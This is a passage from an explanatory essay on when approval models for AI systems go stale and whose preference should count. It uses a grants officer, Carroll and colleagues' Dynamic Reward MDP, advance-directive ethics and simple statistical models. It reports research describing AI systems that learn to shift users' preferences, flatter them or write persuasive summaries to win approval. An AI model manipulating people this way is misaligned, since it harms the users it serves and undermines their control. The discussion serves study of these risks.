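Harry and Feng support the broader idea with decades of personality research in which people's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than the average person differed from others. For approval models, though, variation between settings is a different problem from staleness. If the officer judges drafts more generously after visiting a shelter than at her desk, a model fitted to her judgments at the desk will mispredict her judgments after a visit, whether that visit is the next morning or the next year, and retraining it more often at the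 desk won't help. The developer would need to record the setting as part of the context x, or decide which setting should count.

### When a relevant change is likely

The first premise is hard to defend when only a few days pass without news. Answers the same person gives a few days apart differ mainly because of noise, and on clear-cut choices they hardly differ at all. If a model is fitted on Monday, asking the officer to choose on Thursday adds little, unless reading the drafts changes her mind, which could happen on any day.

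Over several months, how much a person's preferences change depends largely on what has happened to them. Among frail people recovering from an acute illness, 39 per cent changed their rating of extending life by more than a point within 24 weeks, and 14 to 20 per cent changed their ratings of the other aims by that much. A doctor using preferences from before such an illness should expect some of them to be out of date, even after allowing generously for noise. No comparable study covers people who divide grants. If little has happened to the officer between January and June, any one of her preferences is probably unchanged.

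But a budget depends on many preferences at once. If it rests on twelve criteria and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a real change between updates, the chance that at least one has changed is 46 per cent. A change matters only if it is large enough to alter her choice. Most small shifts would leave drafts A and B in the same order, though they would more easily reorder a list of close competitors.

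A foundation would probably catch more changes in the officer's preferences by updating its model after certain events than by updating it every quarter, provided it heard about those events. In Etkind and colleagues' interviews, changes in preference usually followed a change in how patients understood their health, and sometimes a life event. For the officer, the equivalent might be joining the food bank's board or seeing a year of disappointing results from grantees.

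But if the foundation has heard about the event, it can also ask her what has changed. So the first premise is often easiest to establish where the second is weakest. Live choice has more to add when her weights drift without anyone noticing. The rate of this slow drift remains largely unknown, because the studies of kidney choices lasted two weeks and the longer studies had no short retest to measure noise.

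## Whether the latest preference should decide

A person's earlier preference is sometimes a better guide than her later one, which can be a lapse she soon regrets or the product of someone else's influence. The argument for live choice has so far rested on the assumption that the grants officer's June preference is right and the approval model's January scores are out of date. But if her preference changed in one of these ways, a model that still predicts the earlier one may serve her better than her own choice would.

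Carroll and colleagues open with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order her fast food. The assistant can't follow both of her instructions.

The officer could be in the same position. Suppose that in January she asked the foundation to hold her to her track-record criterion, because the year before she had been won over by a charming applicant with no results. If in June she picks draft B, which puts less weight on track record, she is making the kind of choice she asked the foundation to prevent.

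### Preferences that can change

AI researchers often describe a planning problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected total reward. Because the reward function stays fixed, the question of whose judgement counts does not arise.

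Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward MDP adds the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their judgement. The transition rule becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same step can be good under one reward function and bad under another. In the officer's case, θ includes her weights, which were 3 and 1 in January and are 2 and 3 in June.

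A developer has to decide which θ to use when scoring each step. The *initial-reward* objective uses the person's original state of mind throughout, so the system maximises Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ). The *real-time* objective uses the person's state of mind at each step, so the system maximises Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ).

### How present approval can reward changing the person

The real-time objective can reward a system for changing people, although it sounds respectful. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, but he returns to his original values if the system then leaves him alone. A step of influence is worth −100 by his original values and +100 by his altered ones.

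Over H steps of influence, the system collects a total reward of −100 + 100(H − 1). That is −100 for one step, 0 for two, 100 for three and 800 for ten. Leaving Bob alone yields comparatively little, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead gets more reward by influencing him, even if nobody programmed it to change him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which the change is permanent. If the person's average reward per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system with a long enough horizon will bring the change about, however much reward it loses at first.

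A system can score higher by influencing a person even when the person objects to the influence both before and after. In another example, the original self rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0, while the altered self rates them 25 and 20. Both selves want the system to leave them alone. But the system influences the person at every step, because it soon scores 20 a step that way instead of 5.

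That result relies on comparing numbers from a person's earlier and later selves. An approval model's scores don't support this comparison because their zero point is arbitrary. If a developer adds up scores across a period in which the person changed, part of the total is also arbitrary.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a commercial version of the problem. Over many interactions, a system could shift a user towards wants that profit its owner, and then appear to serve the user's wishes. Letting the user choose each time would offer little protection, because those choices would reflect the altered preferences.

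### How a frozen model can hold a person in place

An approval model that a developer fits once and never updates comes closest to the initial-reward objective. If Bob has his original values when the developer fits the model, the system leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and if he recovers by chance, it works to make him one again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their more ordinary example is a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient, Charlie, approves of at the start. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may keep encouraging them after he would have begun to question them.

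The initial-reward objective can also push people away from their original preferences. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition motivates him to write, then keeps him writing even though he now rates every step at −10.

Retraining helps Derek but not Bob. If the developer refits the model at every step, the system stops pushing Derek as soon as he is unhappy, because it is now fitted to his new judgements. It keeps pushing Bob, because his new judgements favour what it is doing. New data therefore correct the model when a person dislikes what the system has done to them, but reinforce it when the system has made them like the change.

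In the officer's case, lock-in would be milder. The January scores fill her lists with drafts that favour groups with a track record, so she reads less about new ones and has fewer chances to change her mind. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of the same effect across a society. If many people use assistants that aim to satisfy the preferences they infer, the feedback could keep people attached to old values and slow the evolution of values generally.

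### A single decision has no long horizon

Unlike Bob's case, the officer's decision in June has only one step. The generator produces five drafts, she picks one, and the January scores don't include anything she might approve later. If Bob's case also had only one step, showing him conspiracy theories would lose 100 in reward and gain nothing later. A frozen model making a single decision therefore gains nothing by changing the officer's values to win future approval.

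A system can still influence the decision itself. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves readers disillusioned, and a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. Looking further ahead reveals the disillusionment, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues explain flattery by chatbots in a similar way, and users' immediate ratings were part of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. If a developer rewarded the generator whenever the officer picked its top draft, the generator might learn to write a more persuasive summary for that draft instead of a better budget.

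A system can also acquire a long horizon by accident. Some video services train a model to predict how long a person will keep watching in a session, then recommend the video with the highest prediction. Each recommendation looks like a single step, but Carroll and colleagues show that if the service keeps retraining the model on the results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up behaving as if it had planned the whole session. A foundation would create the same incentive if it scored each list by how many drafts the officer went on to approve that year.

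The framework fits real approval models loosely in two other ways. An approval model often blends answers from many people at different times, so it may not match any one person's θ. And θ includes hunger, tiredness and mistaken beliefs, because present methods for learning rewards can't reliably separate them from preferences. Carroll and colleagues themselves find it strange to call a change of belief a change in reward function. A rule that always followed the officer's latest θ would respond to a bad night's sleep as well as to her new concern for small organisations.

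### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives on several small examples. The Diana example has the same mathematical structure as the Bob example. Diana is lying on the sofa, tired, scrolling through bad news. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. Once she is energised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would side with the energised Diana and with the original Bob. The table assumes that Bob starts with his original values and Diana starts tired.

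| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Influences Bob and nudges Diana? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Yes | No |
| Final | The person at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Initial | The person at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how they change | No | No |
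| Myopic | The person now, for one step only | No | Yes |
| Privileged | Whichever state of mind the developer considers correct | Depends | Depends |
| Pareto | All the person's possible states of mind, none of which may find the result worse than inaction | No | No |

Bob and Diana share a column because no rule based only on the rewards and transitions can treat them differently. The constrained and Pareto objectives protect Bob and Derek but also leave Diana on the sofa. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

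The Pareto objective sometimes permits action. Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. For the officer, though, draft A ranks above draft B under her January weights and below it under her June weights. Whether the system may propose either draft depends on what would happen to the money if it did nothing.

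Carroll and colleagues made up the examples and chose the numbers, so the comparison shows how each objective can fail but not how often it would. It also assumes that the system knows every possible reward function and how the person moves between them. They think this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the problem remains even with perfect information. They are still cautiously hopeful, since people manage to help friends who change, even without a theory of which self to serve.

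### Limits on influence instead of a single judge

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply directly to Carroll and colleagues. They object that the Pareto objective would often recommend doing nothing, because inaction always passes its test. In their view, influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so developers should set limits on it. The system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy further conditions. Three of these bear on the present question:

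- **Later endorsement.** At the end of the period, the person should not judge that some readily available alternative would have been better.
- **Bounded influence.** The person's preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline, such as no intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- **No worsening of factual errors.** The system should not make the beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate.

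Later endorsement alone wouldn't protect Bob, because by the end he is a conspiracy theorist and approves. The condition on factual errors would protect him if the conspiracy theories are false. Diana's nudge gives her no false beliefs, so it could meet all three conditions if the limit on influence allows for one exercise session. None of the eight objectives could separate Bob from Diana, but these conditions can, because they depend on whether the person has been misled, which the rewards leave out.

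That doesn't settle the officer's case. She and her January self may agree on all the facts and differ only on how much small organisations matter. Whoever sets the limit on influence then decides how much change is too much. Kanwal and Tran leave open the limits, the baseline and how to measure preferences. They also accept that no intervention is the wrong baseline where a person's existing course is harmful, as in addiction.

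### Choosing ahead and choosing now

People can lapse even when no manipulative system is involved. In *Predicting Hunger*, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later, from healthy options such as fruit and unhealthy ones such as chocolate bars. When the day came, the researchers let them choose again. Among people who made both choices just after lunch, 26 per cent picked an unhealthy snack in advance and 70 per cent picked one on the day.

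Economists often explain such reversals by present bias, in which people multiply the value of everything that isn't immediate by a factor β below 1. Suppose a chocolate bar gives 4 units of pleasure, and fruit gives 1 unit of pleasure and 5 units of later health benefits. A week ahead, all of these benefits are in the future, so the chocolate is worth 4β, the fruit is worth 6β, and the person prefers the fruit. On the day, the chocolate is worth 4 and the fruit 1 + 5β. If β is 0.5, the fruit is worth only 3.5, so the person prefers the chocolate, even though their tastes are the same on both days.

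An approval model fitted to people's advance choices would seem out of date once the snacks arrived. Retraining it on what they chose on the day would improve its predictions, but it would also teach the system to offer chocolate to people who had planned to eat fruit.

The advance choice isn't necessarily the right one. Choosing fruit for next week means giving up nothing now, and it makes a good impression on a researcher. Like the later choices, the advance choices also depended partly on a passing state, in this case how hungry people were when they chose. Among people due to receive the snack just after lunch, 42 per cent of those who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy one, compared with 26 per cent of those who had just eaten. For snacks due in the late afternoon, the figures were 78 and 56 per cent.

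The officer faces less temptation, because most of the benefits of her grants go to other people and arrive later. But some unpleasant consequences are immediate. If draft B cuts the grant of an organisation she has worked with for years, she may have to phone its director that afternoon. Her monthly comparisons for retraining don't lead to calls like that, because no money depends on them, so they resemble choices made in advance more than her pick in June does. The two could differ systematically even if she made them an hour apart, and a developer who sees the difference could easily mistake it for a change in her values.

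### The dispute over advance directives

Medical ethicists have argued for decades about whether a patient's earlier or later wishes should decide her care. In an advance directive, a competent person sets out which treatments she would accept if she could no longer decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student had described her as one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches and read mysteries, although her place in the book jumped about. Dworkin supposes that, before her illness, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia.

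Dworkin argues that Margo's carers should follow the document. People have experiential interests, in how their lives feel from the inside, and critical interests, in whether their lives go well by their own convictions. Margo can still enjoy experiences, but he thinks she can no longer judge her life as a whole. Her last such judgement is the one in the document. Ignoring it because she is cheerful now would override the only autonomous choice she has made on the question.

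Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that this would sacrifice a contented patient to a person who no longer exists in the relevant sense. She doubts that healthy people know enough about dementia to decide in advance what life with it would be worth. They can't foresee how they will feel or which treatments will exist, and nobody makes them discuss the document with a doctor before signing it. She also points out that many people don't live by a grand plan that dementia could spoil. Dresser would have carers base their decisions on what they can see Margo enjoys and what causes her pain.

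In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska rejects an assumption behind Dworkin's argument. She argues that many patients with Alzheimer's can still value things, not just want them, even after they lose the ability to plan around their values. If she is right, such a patient's present view has some of the authority that Dworkin gives only to the patient's earlier view.

Dworkin's position supports Alice's earlier instruction less than it seems to. He considers a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one out of weakness. The man later does beg, while still competent, and Dworkin thinks that respect for his autonomy doesn't require doctors to ignore the plea. An earlier decision governs only when the person has lost the capacity to make a new one. Alice and the officer still have that capacity, so Dworkin and Dresser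 would agree that the latest choice prevails in both cases, although they would disagree about Margo.

The earlier instruction can still matter. Alice's assistant could remind her of what she asked for and why, then order the food if she insists. The foundation could likewise show the officer her January note before she confirms draft B.

### Choices that count whatever they reveal

Dworkin's Witness suggests that a competent person's choice has authority even when it is a poor guide to what she values. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes three reasons to want outcomes to depend on our choices. Choice can have instrumental value, as when a diner orders for herself because her choice is a good sign of what she will enjoy. This reason weakens if she doesn't know the cuisine and her companion does. Choice can also have representative value. Someone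 choosing an anniversary present for his wife wants it to express his own thoughts about her, which a better present picked by an expert would not do. Finally, choice can have symbolic value, because when adults normally decide something for themselves, taking the decision away from one of them marks that person as incompetent.

Only the instrumental value of choice depends on how well the choice tracks the person's preferences, so staleness affects only that value. Even if the officer's preferences had not changed since January and the model predicted her choices perfectly, she could still object to the foundation acting on the prediction without asking her. Like Chang's argument about hard choices, this is a reason for live choice that does not depend on preference change.

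The debate over patient preference predictors bears on how far accurate prediction can replace choice. When patients can't decide, doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. In a systematic review, *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that relatives and other surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler (2014) proposed supplementing surrogates' judgements with a statistical predictor based on the preferences of similar patients. Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) objected that this treats a patient as a member of a group, much as a court would if it convicted someone because most people like him were guilty. To answer such objections, Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised predictor, a language model trained on the patient's own writings and past decisions.

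All these proposals are for patients who can't choose. One explanation is that choice has authority of its own, so a prediction may fill in for a missing choice but not replace an available one. Another is that competent patients usually know best and are easy to ask, so accuracy alone would explain the restriction. These explanations have different implications when the predictor is better than the patient. Christiano thinks a prediction of someone's considered verdict could beat the verdict they give in a hurry. But few people would let a hospital operate on a competent patient who was refusing because she would have agreed with more time to think. The hospital should give her that time instead. This case supports the view that a choice's authority is separate from its accuracy.

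The representative value is weaker for the officer, because the money isn't hers and the grants aren't meant to express her personality. Her authority comes from her job, since the board appointed her to decide and can ask for her reasons and replace her if they are poor. The board can't hold a prediction of her verdict accountable in this way. Her authority gives her a right to live choice, but it doesn't oblige her to read five drafts each time. She could also exercise it by telling the system to handle small renewals alone, or to go ahead unless she objects within three days.

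### Telling a revision from a lapse

If the officer may decide, she still has to judge whether to trust her new preference, and the developer has to judge whether to train on it. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that when a person's moral judgements shift, the preference an AI should follow depends on why they shifted. Of the 404 people in its study of kidney choices, 153 were in the less stable half both for their answers to repeated pairs and for the decision rules inferred from their choices. Models fitted to these people's individual choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than those fitted to the steadiest group. Since choices alone don't show why someone changed, the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

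The simplest test is to wait. If the officer still prefers draft B a week later, tiredness, hunger or a difficult phone call is unlikely to explain it. The foundation need only delay decisions that depart from her standing criteria and can wait. A week matters little when the grants run for a year, but it could do serious harm if the youth shelter can't pay its staff on Friday. Waiting doesn't help against lasting influence. Bob, for example, would be just as committed to his conspiracy theories after another week of reading them.

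A test based on the cause of a preference works better in Bob's case. Under this test, a preference is suspect if the person would give it up after learning how it came about. Bob might reconsider if he learned that a system had shown him the theories because users changed in this way give higher ratings. The officer dropped her track-record criterion because it shuts out new groups, and knowing this gives her no reason to restore it.

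However, people often don't know what caused their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. 40 per cent preferred the pair on the far right, and 12 per cent preferred the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when asked. The officer may likewise have picked B because it came last, without realising it. But the foundation can record which drafts she saw, in what order and with what summaries, and can reshuffle them to check whether her choice changes.

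**Later endorsement** shows whether she still stands by the choice once its effects are visible. In September, the foundation could show her the June decision and ask whether she would make it again. That is too late to affect the June money, but early enough to decide whether her June choice belongs in the training data. Later endorsement is also the easiest test to pass for the wrong reasons. Bob passes it, and so may anyone who has grown attached to a decision. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their preferences were weak. Her endorsement counts for more if she knows what changed her preference and if the results could have persuaded her that she was wrong.

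These tests also help her decide whether to follow the instruction she gave in January, which she wrote to protect herself from charming applicants. If she has just had lunch with one, the instruction applies, and she should wait before confirming B. If she has spent the morning alone with the drafts and noticed that new groups can never qualify, she can set the instruction aside, because it was meant to guard against something else.

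## How much a choice among outdated proposals can recover

Even when the officer's June preference should decide, she can act on it only by picking one of five drafts selected using the January scores. The last premise in the case for live choice is that one of those drafts serves her current preference. A small model can illustrate how much depends on this premise. Its numbers are assumed, because researchers have barely measured how fast preferences like hers drift.

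### Picking from five tied drafts

Suppose the five drafts tied on the January score. Since then, each draft's value to the officer has changed by a random amount, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_d. When she reads a draft, she estimates its current value with a random error (choice noise) that has standard deviation σ_h. She picks the draft with the highest estimate. Picking at random would gain nothing on average, since the average change is zero.

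Her impressions have a variance of σ_d² + σ_h². The highest of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. For n draws, the corresponding figure is n∫xΦ(x)ⁿ⁻¹φ(x)dx, a special case of the integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. But the winning impression is partly luck. On average, only a fraction σ_d²/(σ_d² + σ_h²) of it reflects a real change in value. Multiplying that fraction by the average height of the winning impression gives her gain over a random pick:

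gain = 1.163 · σ_d² / √(σ_d² + σ_h²)

In this example, σ_d² grows by 0.04 for each month since the last update, in the units of the approval model's scores, and σ_h is 0.5. The table compares her gain with that of an ideal generator, which knows her current values exactly and searches 1,000 drafts that also tied in January. The highest of 1,000 draws is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, according to the approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

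| Time since the last update | Live choice among five drafts | Up-to-date search of 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 1 month | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 6 months | 0.40 | 1.59 |
| 12 months | 0.65 | 2.25 |

After six months, live choice recovers about a quarter of the gain that an up-to-date search would. Most of the shortfall arises because the better drafts aren't on the short list. Even if she perceived the five drafts without error, her gain would rise only from 0.40 to 0.57, still 1.02 less than the search would achieve.

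A real generator's scores wouldn't match her values exactly, even right after retraining. But if they were as noisy as her own impressions, the generator would still gain 1.11, nearly three times her gain, because it compares more drafts.

The assumption that all 1,000 drafts tied in January matters more, because it makes the old scores useless for choosing between them. If the January scores had varied with a standard deviation of 1, the old favourite would still be worth 3.24 more than the average draft after six months, and the best draft 3.61 more. An up-to-date search would then gain only 0.37 over funding the old favourite without asking anyone. So old scores can remain a decent guide when they separate the drafts clearly, and restricting the choice to a short list loses the most value when they don't.

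Her noise may also be greater than 0.5. The formula the developer fitted to her January comparisons implies a standard deviation of about 1.28, which would cut her six-month gain from 0.40 to roughly 0.20.

### When her choice makes things worse

If nothing has changed, live choice can only match the old scores or do worse. Suppose one of two drafts is truly better by 0.5, and the January scores correctly show this. With σ_h at 0.5, she picks the worse draft 24 per cent of the time, so the average loss is 0.24 × 0.5, or about 0.12.

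As the model ages, the old leader becomes less likely to be the better draft, and her choice becomes more useful. With the same drift of 0.04 a month, the two effects balance after just over five months. At six months, she gains about 0.02 on average compared with funding the old leader, which is barely enough to justify an hour of reading. The 0.40 in the table is much larger because it is based on the assumption that the January scores gave no reason to prefer any of the five drafts.

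She could avoid most of this loss by giving the old score some weight alongside her own impression. But she would need to know how much weight it deserved, and people who see a model's score often rely on it too much.

### Sudden changes between updates

Preferences may also stay the same for months and then change all at once, perhaps after the officer joins the food bank's board. Suppose such changes occur at random at an average rate of λ a week. The probability that none has occurred t weeks after an update is e^(−λt). If the developer updates the model every T weeks and decisions fall evenly across that interval, averaging this probability over the interval gives the share of decisions that the model faces with current information. The rest come after an unrecorded change:

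stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

The formula comes from research on search engines, which keep copies of web pages and have to revisit the originals. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, derived the share of copies that are up to date, and the rest are stale. They crawled about 720,000 pages daily for four months and found that the gaps between changes fitted the assumed pattern well. Nobody has comparable data on people's preferences, and life events may come in clusters.

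The table uses λ = 0.05, or one change every twenty weeks on average. Its last column applies the result for two drafts. Live choice loses 0.12 whenever nothing has changed, so its gains in the remaining cases have to make up for that loss.

| Time between updates | Decisions after an unrecorded change | Average gain needed in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.5% | 4.8 |
| 4 weeks | 9.4% | 1.2 |
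| 26 weeks | 44% | 0.15 |

If a change makes the other draft better by 0.5, she finds the better draft 76 per cent of the time and gains 0.38 on average. That is more than enough to justify live choice with half-yearly updates, but far too little with monthly or weekly ones. A larger change could justify live choice even with these more frequent updates. If a new fact makes the draft that used to be better disastrous, as when the youth shelter would close, the gain from switching could far exceed 1.2.

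Cho and Garcia-Molina calculate that keeping 80 per cent of copies current takes about two updates for every change, which for the officer means an update roughly every nine weeks. Timing also matters. With half-yearly updates, the chance of an unrecorded change is 73 per cent if decisions always fall at the end of the interval and 44 per cent if they are spread evenly across it. A foundation that divides its money on known dates should therefore collect fresh comparisons just before each search.

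It may also be better not to track everything. In one of Cho and Garcia-Molina's examples, five pages change between one and five times a day, and the crawler can make only five visits a day. It keeps the most copies current by never visiting the fastest-changing page, because that copy would go out of date almost immediately. By analogy, a developer who can ask the officer only a few questions should ask about criteria that hold for months, and leave questions about the volatile ones until the day of the decision.

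That advice depends on counting every outdated copy as equally bad. When Cho and Garcia-Molina instead minimised how long copies had been out of date, the fastest-changing page received slightly more visits than the others. For grants, the size of the error matters more than whether a copy is outdated or for how long.

### Why the drafts should differ

The six-month gain of 0.40 assumes that the values of the five drafts changed independently. Drafts that a generator selects with one score function often resemble one another, so a change of mind raises or lowers their values together. If the correlation between these changes is 0.8, four-fifths of the variance is shared, and she can't gain from that part by choosing a different draft. Only 0.048 of the original 0.24 variance differs between drafts, and her gain falls to about 0.10.

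A developer could get more varied lists by requiring the drafts to differ in features such as the number of grantees. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) recommend a different kind of variety, where each option would strongly satisfy a different set of preferences that the person might plausibly have. They point out that listing the options with the highest expected scores doesn't usually produce a good list.

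The three drafts from the earlier example show why. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the officer's weights are still 3 and 1, and a 30 per cent chance that they are now 2 and 3.

| Draft | Score by old weights | Score by new weights | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.75 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.74 |
| C | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.41 |

The two drafts with the highest expected scores are A and B, but A and C make a better list if she reliably picks the draft she prefers. With the old weights she picks A from either list, and with the new weights she gets C instead of B.

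Viappiani and Boutilier describe a quick way to find such lists. The system starts with any list and replaces each option with the one that would be best if the person picked that option. If the list is A and B, picking B would imply the new weights, for which C is best, so C replaces B. On a dataset of 506 options, their procedure took 0.05 seconds, while an exact search for the best question took two weeks.

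They also prove that, if people choose without error, the list with the best expected pick is the most informative question the system can ask in one step. The foundation can therefore use the same list to give the officer good options now and to learn about her preferences for September.

With choice noise, a more varied list can be worse for her. Her January comparisons imply enough noise that, if her weights haven't changed, she would pick C over A by mistake 27 per cent of the time. Because C is so much worse by her old weights, the list of A and C would then be worth about 0.11 less to her than the list of A and B. If her weights have changed, it would be worth about 0.28 more. The varied list is therefore better only when the chance of a change exceeds 28 per cent. Under the sudden-change formula, the chance would be that high with half-yearly updates but not with monthly ones.

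This method also needs a list of the ways her preferences might have changed. The developer had never considered fairness to new groups, so no plausible set of weights would have produced a draft that favours them. The cruder kind of variety can help here, since a rule that at least one draft must fund mostly new grantees doesn't require anyone to predict her objection.

### Letting her reject the list

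If all five drafts share a fault, the officer needs a way to refuse them. The list could include a "none of these" answer that triggers a new search. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, build this answer into the reward model itself. Their training data let the judge reject every option, and the probability of picking draft i becomes

P(i) = e^(R_i) / (1 + Σ e^(R_j))

where R_i is the draft's score, the sum covers all the drafts on the list, and the 1 stands for "none of these", which has a score of 0. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these have a meaningful zero: a positive score means that the judge would more often accept the draft than reject it.

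Rho and Lee tested this with a small language model that continued 1,000 film reviews. An automatic sentiment classifier stood in for human judges and counted positive continuations as acceptable. Taking the best of 32 continuations rather than just one raised average quality, but the number of unacceptable continuations that the reward model approved rose from 104 to 210.

They then generated the continuations in two batches of 16, stopping after the first if its best candidate passed a threshold. After the second batch, the threshold was stricter, and the system could decline to answer if no candidate passed. Wrong approvals fell to 63, while average quality fell only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466.

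The simulated judge never changed its standards, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when preferences change after training. A threshold learned in January can go out of date just as the ranking can. The system might then approve a draft the officer would now refuse, which is a reason to let her give the "none of these" answer herself.

Her refusal would indicate that the values of all five drafts had fallen together, which picking the least bad one wouldn't reveal. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, suppose she could judge the shared change perfectly and ask for a different kind of list whenever it was negative. One such replacement would gain about 0.17 on average, more than the 0.10 she gains by choosing within the list.

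But the replacement has to be different. If the generator searches again with the same January scores, it will probably return the next five drafts of the same kind. Even if the second five were independent of the first, choosing among ten tied drafts would raise her gain only from 0.40 to 0.53. So when she refuses, she should give a reason that the generator can use.

Rho and Lee treat frequent rejections as a sign of a weak generator and advise developers against removing them to balance the training data. A rising rejection rate could likewise be a sign that a foundation's approval model is out of date. But acting on rejections takes time, and someone has to decide what happens to the money if no list satisfies her before the shelter's payroll is due.

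### Consulting her only when change is likely

Live choice gains little just after an update and can do harm when nothing has changed, so the foundation might consult the officer only when it suspects a change. The simplest way to do this is to refer a decision to her when the model's confidence is low.

Jain and colleagues tested this kind of routing in fact-checking. Their AI rated each sentence 50 times, and they measured its confidence as the share of valid ratings that matched the most common verdict. When confidence was 0.62 or lower, as it was for 280 of 1,918 sentences (about 15 per cent), human raters decided instead. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time, and the human raters' majority verdict was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7 per cent for the AI alone to 89.3 per cent with routing, and to 91.3 per cent when the human raters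 could see the search results and quotations the AI had found.

The human raters' overall accuracy was 80.6 per cent, much lower than the AI's, so referring every sentence to them would have made the results worse. The routing worked because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and the humans' accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences that were difficult for the AI. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

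Confidence means something different for an approval model. In fact-checking, low confidence usually indicates that the AI lacks evidence, which a person may be able to find. An approval model's confidence can be low simply because the officer is indifferent between two drafts, and if the model is up to date, asking her then gains nothing. Its confidence also doesn't fall as its data age, so the system would keep deciding many outdated cases on its own.

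A developer can partly correct for this by accounting for the model's age. With the assumed drift of 0.04 a month, the chance that a lead of 0.5 has reversed is about 0.01 per cent after a week, 4 per cent after a month and 24 per cent after six months. For a lead of 1.5, the chance after six months is only 1.5 per cent. The foundation could, for example, consult her only when the chance exceeds 10 per cent, so it wouldn't need to ask her when the lead is large or the model was updated recently. This requires an estimate of how fast her preferences drift, and it doesn't account for sudden changes.

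For those, the foundation could ask her a single clear-cut question before each search. Given one pair of draft summaries described earlier, she would choose the one that favours small organisations 20 per cent of the time under her old weights and 80 per cent under her new ones. The foundation should interpret her answer according to how long ago it updated the model. Suppose changes occur at the rate assumed above and each has the same effect on her weights. With half-yearly updates, if she picks the summary that favours small organisations, the chance that her preferences have changed rises from 44 to 76 per cent, which is a good reason to refit the model and show her a full list. With weekly updates, the same answer raises the chance only from 2.5 to 9 per cent, and choice noise is still the more likely explanation.
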